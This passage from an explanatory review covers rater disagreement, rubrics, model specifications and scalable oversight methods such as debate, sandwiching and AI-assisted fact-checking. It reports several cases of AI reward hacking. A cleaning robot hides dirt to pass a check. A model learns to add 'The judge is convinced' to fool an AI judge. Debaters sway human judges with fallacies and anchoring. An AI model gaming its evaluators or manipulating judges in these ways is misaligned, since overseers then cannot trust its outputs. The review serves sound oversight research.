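Other legal studies show that shared criteria may not be enough to make raters agree. In one, shared criteria did not make marking consistent without moderation, in which markers compare and discuss their grades. In *JudgmentBench*, the attorneys who applied rubrics had a reliability of only 0.44.

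High-stakes exams add other safeguards to shared guidelines. Markers practise on the same scripts, two people grade each script independently, and a third resolves large differences. Organisers also mix in scripts with known scores to catch markers who have become stricter or more lenient. This last safeguard is especially relevant to rating model answers because it compares raters with a standard set in advance, while the others mostly compare raters with one another.

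### Rubrics that include the answer

Raters can't learn which answer is accurate from general advice to reward accuracy, but a rubric for one question can include the solution. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separated the effects of the solution and the scoring criteria. The judges were language models, and no human graded the answers, so the results are only suggestive about human raters.

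The main experiment used questions from Taiwanese national exams. A further test removed parts of the rubric for 12 of these questions. Six model judges graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither. The reliability figures below are intraclass correlations.

| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and scoring criteria | 0.880 |
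| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change reliability as long as the judges still had the official answer. When they had neither, reliability fell and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the gaps between good and bad answers shrank by about two-thirds.

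These results fit the argument about what guidelines can do. On exam questions, the judges' main problem was presumably not knowing the answer, and the official answer supplied it. An official answer would probably help a human crowdworker more than an expert who already knows the subject, but Lin didn't test this.

The six judges were two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. They may have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes, although they gave nearly full marks to the official answers and no marks to blank ones. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and on these the judges barely distinguished between answers even with the full rubric. The finding therefore applies to questions with a fairly definite solution.

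Open-ended questions have no complete answer for raters to copy from. In another part of the Korean study, an annotator planted false information in 88 answers that raters had scored highly. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers kept the 54 answers in which all three recognised the error and discarded the other 34. If reviewers erred independently, each would have recognised an error about 85% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61, or 54 out of 88). The reviewers knew which passage to judge, whereas a rater scoring the whole answer would have had to find it first.

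The same researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rubric and the reference answer for those 54 answers. Each model pointed out the planted error in only nine of them. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But a reference answer to an open question still includes only some of the facts that another good answer might mention, so a grader can't catch every error by checking against it.

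Checklists have a similar gap. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, turned instructors' solutions to business school cases into lists of criteria, averaging about 14 per question. They acknowledge that this scoring checks whether an answer meets each criterion, but not whether it makes false or unsupported statements elsewhere. A consulting report could therefore earn full marks even if it recommended a purchase based on an invented statistic.

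Even when the criteria cover an error, a grader may deduct too few points for it. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three model-written judgments for a public-procurement exam. The grading model had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. When points are simply added up, many small merits can outweigh one fatal mistake. Legal scholars recommend deciding in advance which errors should fail an answer, but the study didn't test whether such a rule would have led the model to fail these three.

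Detailed rubrics also take a lot of time to write. For one Chinese legal benchmark, each question and its rubric took about three hours of experts' time. That time is easier to justify for a benchmark, which can reuse the same rubric for every new model, than for requests that a user types once.

### Model specifications

Since nobody can write a rubric for every request, developers also need general rules. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines for creating RLHF data. Such a document can cover when a model should refuse, when it should ask what the user meant and how it should express uncertainty.

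Many of the disputes in MultiPref were of this kind. One in five involved two answers that both declined the request but in different ways, for example by lecturing the user or suggesting professional help. Raters who know the developer's policy on refusals have less reason to disagree. HelpSteer2 had no such disputes in the sample, so the benefit of a specification depends heavily on what users ask.

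Judges who don't know a developer's policy may penalise a model for following it. Zhang and colleagues identified the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model scores the answers. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the automatic judge always scored the complying answer higher. On six unclear requests, a model asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them. A developer could reasonably prefer caution or clarification in these cases, and human raters who had never seen its specification might well vote against those answers.

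Raters may still have to interpret a published rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on situations in which two legitimate principles conflicted, and found more than 70,000 in which the models' behaviour diverged significantly. Three language models then judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and they often disagreed about the same answer. The researchers had looked for conflicts, so ordinary requests should cause less disagreement. Trained human raters who can discuss hard cases might also interpret the rules more consistently than the model judges did.

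Specifications probably do least to improve agreement about the technical errors discussed in earlier sections. Two raters can agree that a model should never present a faulty proof as sound and still disagree about whether a particular proof is faulty.

### The cost of forced agreement

Guidelines can raise agreement by hiding differences that a developer would want to know about. If half of users like long explanations and half like short ones, a rule favouring short explanations makes ratings consistent, but they no longer show that half the users are dissatisfied.

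Developers already lose much of this information when they combine votes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap was almost as large when raters strongly favoured opposite answers (1.34 points on average) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57 points).

They also trained reward models to predict a range of likely ratings for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, this kind of model and a standard one both chose the answer that raters preferred about 66% of the time, but the new model was better at identifying disputed pairs. It had a 0.615 chance of ranking a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one, compared with 0.458 for the standard model, which is slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a developer can keep some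 record of disagreement without giving up accuracy, provided the raters were free to disagree.

A rubric can also penalise an answer for being right in an unexpected way. Nagl gives the example of a law exam in which question A carries four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a defensible case for no has nothing to say about B. If the marker grades her out of ten, she can't score more than four, and if the marker grades her out of four, she can get full marks for less work. The examiner has to foresee this path and write a separate rule for it. A model can likewise lose marks for correctly explaining that a user's question rests on a false premise, if the rubric lists the steps of an answer that accepts the premise.

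The most serious cost arises when the guideline itself is wrong, because it then gives every rater the same error. Suppose that raters without a rubric are each right about 75% of the time and err independently. A rubric raises this to 90% on most questions, but on one question in ten it contains a mistake that every rater follows. Agreement between two raters rises from 62.5% to about 84%. The accuracy of a majority vote then depends on how many raters there are:

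| Raters | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 81% |
| 3 | 84% | 87% |
| 9 | 95% | 90% |

The flawed rubric still helps when there are one or three raters. Nine raters do better without it, because their independent mistakes largely cancel out, but adding raters doesn't remove the rubric's mistakes. In practice, raters without a rubric also share errors, so a large unguided group would have a smaller advantage than the table shows.

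A developer could look for mistakes in a rubric by having a few qualified people judge some of the answers without it. If their verdicts repeatedly differ from those of the raters who used the rubric, someone should check the rubric before assuming that the people who worked without it are wrong.

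## Why is this a problem of scalable oversight, and does AI assistance help?

General guidelines can't reveal an error that a rater lacks the knowledge or time to find, so she needs a better way to judge the answer. Researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight, and it began years before ChatGPT.

### Origins of the idea

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hid the dirt would score well on that check. A three-minute vote on a research report is also a quick substitute for careful evaluation. The paper suggests combining a few careful evaluations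 with many quick ones.

Anyone can inspect an office carefully, though it takes a long time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that some outputs, such as complex code, are hard for people to evaluate at all. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable. It considers the problem fundamental when people judge a task badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. Crowdworkers who spent under three minutes on a pair of answers may have made many tractable mistakes.

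Three proposals from 2018 use models to help people judge other models. In one of them, iterated amplification (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei), a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the results. Developers train the next model to produce the combined answer directly, and that model then helps with harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, trains helper models to do part of the evaluation. For a research report, one helper might check the citations while another looks for missing topics. People rate reports with this help, and the models trained on their ratings can then help evaluate a harder task. OpenAI's CriticGPT amounts to one step of this process.

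Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who would never have found a flaw could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

### Better instructions or better means of judging

Many disagreements between raters don't require scalable oversight. Raters may want different things from an answer, and the developer then needs to write better instructions, because a debate can't settle a question such as how long an explanation ought to be. If raters can't detect an answer's errors, the developer needs better ways to judge it, such as tests, more time, more expertise or AI assistance.

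Rater agreement is a poor warning sign of undetected errors because it can stay steady while raters miss more of them. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators went from catching most wrong answers to missing most of them after the model was trained. If two evaluators erred independently, their agreement on the wrong answers would still have risen slightly, from 52% to 55%.

A more useful warning comes from giving raters some answers with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they catch. Researchers also test oversight methods this way.

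### Sandwiching

To test whether a method helps people judge what they couldn't judge alone, researchers need tasks whose answers someone else can verify. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, chose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-experts and current models fail. The non-experts work with the model to get the best answers they can, without asking a specialist. The gold labels come from the specialists.

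Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model's knowledge falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts stand in for humanity supervising a future system that outperforms everyone.

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest form of help, letting people chat with an unreliable assistant. These people did substantially better than both the model alone and people working unaided. This is encouraging because the participants evidently didn't just copy the assistant's answers. But the experiment only works on tasks where specialists can still establish the right answer, so we have to extrapolate from its results to tasks that nobody can judge.

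### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested AI help on fact-checking, a task that raters already do for real products. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the gold label.

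In the first round, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without AI help, though they could search the web. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models now outperform. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of outputs that gave this verdict.

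| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The majority vote was less accurate than it would have been if raters had erred independently. Five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The study reports 80.6% for the majority vote, while an appendix gives 84.7% without explaining the difference. The scoring of ties and "can't assess" answers may account for part of the shortfall from 90%, but raters still seem to have often failed on the same sentences.

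On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The benefit of handing those sentences to people follows from a short formula:

gain = share of sentences handed over × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People corrected a net of about 30 sentences. This approach resembles the 2016 suggestion of reserving careful evaluation for the cases where it is most useful. The approach worked because the AI's confidence roughly matched its accuracy and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on these sentences.

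But this method can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The AI's overall accuracy implies that it got about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences wrong, and people couldn't overrule it on any of those. Even perfect human judgement on the 280 would have raised the total to only 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates the result slightly, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

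The study's raters judged single sentences because good gold labels for whole answers were harder to collect. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI assistance would help raters notice omissions, or contradictions between distant passages.

### Why showing the AI's verdict backfired

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people on the sentences where it was itself unreliable. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups, with an average of 72 people taking part in each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Three of the groups show the main pattern on the 280 sentences:

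| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the rest of that row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It also occurred when raters saw the verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning, even though the AI's confidence was low for every sentence it got wrong. When raters saw only the verdict, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

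The instructions repeatedly warned raters that the AI could be wrong. In a follow-up, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that clearly improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. A likely reason is that a rater who reads a quotation can reach the correct conclusion even if the AI didn't. If she sees the AI's verdict instead, she can accept or reject it, and accepting it is less work.

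Over-reliance also leads people to make the same errors as the AI. Passing doubtful sentences to people helps only if they make mistakes on different sentences from the AI, and they are less likely to do so after seeing its conclusions.

### Why help stopped working as raters improved

The 91.3% in the earlier table comes from a further round, in which 264 people saw only the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. But people who had taken part before could join this round, while the unaided votes behind the 89.3% came from the first round. The difference between the two figures therefore mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of practice.

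A final wave of experiments suggests that practice accounted for much of the improvement. Individual raters working unaided now scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. When their majority votes replaced the AI's judgements on the 280 least certain sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for raters who saw the evidence, so the AI's help added almost nothing. Evidence probably did help less practised raters, since the earlier ten-group experiment had spread experienced people evenly across the groups.

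Other AI help had begun to make raters less accurate. On the 280 sentences, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time unaided but 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence.

One explanation is that AI help gives raters information but also tempts them to defer to the AI. Practised raters gain less from the information because they can already find much of it themselves, and they would lose more accuracy by deferring. On these sentences, adopting the AI's verdict would have lowered a less practised rater's accuracy by about 7 points on average (from 67.3% to 60.5%) and a practised rater's by about 14. These averages may reflect weaker raters dropping out between waves as well as people learning.

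This complicates any plan to design an assistant once and give it to every rater. Help that improves crowdworkers' ratings may make experts' ratings worse, and a better AI rater would again change which kind of help works for whom.

### Debate with human judges

Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters a short AI-written debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from unaided raters, though they didn't over-rely on the AI. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and these raters had twice as much text to read as raters given the next longest kind of help.

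*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes several other experiments, which also gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer QuALITY's questions about long passages. Debate was more successful in a 2023 experiment where the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges information they lack.

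Debate experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. Consultancy imitates the position of a rater who hears only one persuasive case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued each case with references to sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

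| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Its advantage over a single adviser was much larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points), mostly because the adviser lowered their accuracy. For sceptics, debate's final lead over the adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

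A single adviser could be very persuasive when wrong. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the correct one, and only 49.3% of these judges kept the correct answer.

The comparison understates the value of an adviser, though, because an ordinary assistant is usually right more than half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges chose the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would match debate, and a more reliable one would beat it. Debate is therefore most useful when people have no good reason to trust the model, which is also the case that worries scalable oversight researchers.

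Carro and colleagues ran a newer and larger set of experiments, with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three turns each of at most 100 words, and each person judged one case. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

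Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it, a statistically significant increase. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below 50%, so people who changed their answers at random would also have improved. The group's final score is not clearly better than coin-tossing, which would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

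The researchers also pooled these judges with others who had read debates before discussing them in groups. In this larger sample, 61.3% were right after the debate, a result less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy was about 75% among the judges who reported the most confidence. Confidence might therefore help developers decide which human verdicts need a further check, as it did for the AI rater's verdicts.

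Majority votes by groups of judges were right 62.5% of the time after debate, and 65.3% when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence. Letting people discuss the case did not improve accuracy (63.0% before discussion, 62.2% after). The task was simpler than judging a long report or a proof, since judges chose between two factual statements. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

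How a debater argues can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for longer arguments alone was 11.1 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

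Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the truthful side went first may simply have been easier. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that had shifted at least one AI judge's verdict, so the 8.6-point figure may overstate the effect of such techniques in general.

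These findings mean that training models to win debates could reward techniques that sway judges, just as training on ordinary ratings can reward convincing errors. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether judges would do better with only one side of the argument.

Developers could replace the human judge with a model, but that model may be open to similar exploitation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. A model with no opponent learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced". With a weaker judge, an extra rebuttal turn largely made up for the loss in accuracy.

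However, AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 but not of most other models. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When the parts still need judgement

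Many scalable oversight methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that experts may still disagree on some of the parts.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a plan to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. A person could check whether an agent's code ran correctly. But someone must also decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues say the 2018 proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

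The objection also applies to more ordinary answers. HealthBench already splits the assessment of a medical answer into separate criteria, yet pairs of physicians still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If neither physician has made a mistake, a debate between models won't show which physician is right.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task can still help. People don't need to find every part easy, as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question whether this holds for research on AI safety.

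Splitting a report into parts may not be enough if people have to judge every part. Suppose that raters accept 70% of sound reports when they judge each report as a whole. They then judge ten parts separately and pass a report only if they accept all ten. If they accept each sound part 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will pass only about 35% of sound reports (0.9¹⁰). To match the original 70%, they would need to accept each sound part about 96.5% of the time.

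Debate could avoid this accumulation of errors because the judge rules only on the part of the answer that the debaters dispute. If an honest debater challenges the one faulty part, a judge who is right 90% of the time on single parts will usually catch the error. But a dishonest debater can attack a sound answer where judges are least reliable, which may be where experts disagree.

Even correct verdicts on the parts can be hard to combine. Suppose that ten studies each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the 20% comes entirely from one assumption they all share, the chance is 20%. A reviewer who checks each study separately could therefore describe its uncertainty correctly every time and still be far too confident about the ten together. Bowkis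 and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to handle such connections between studies.
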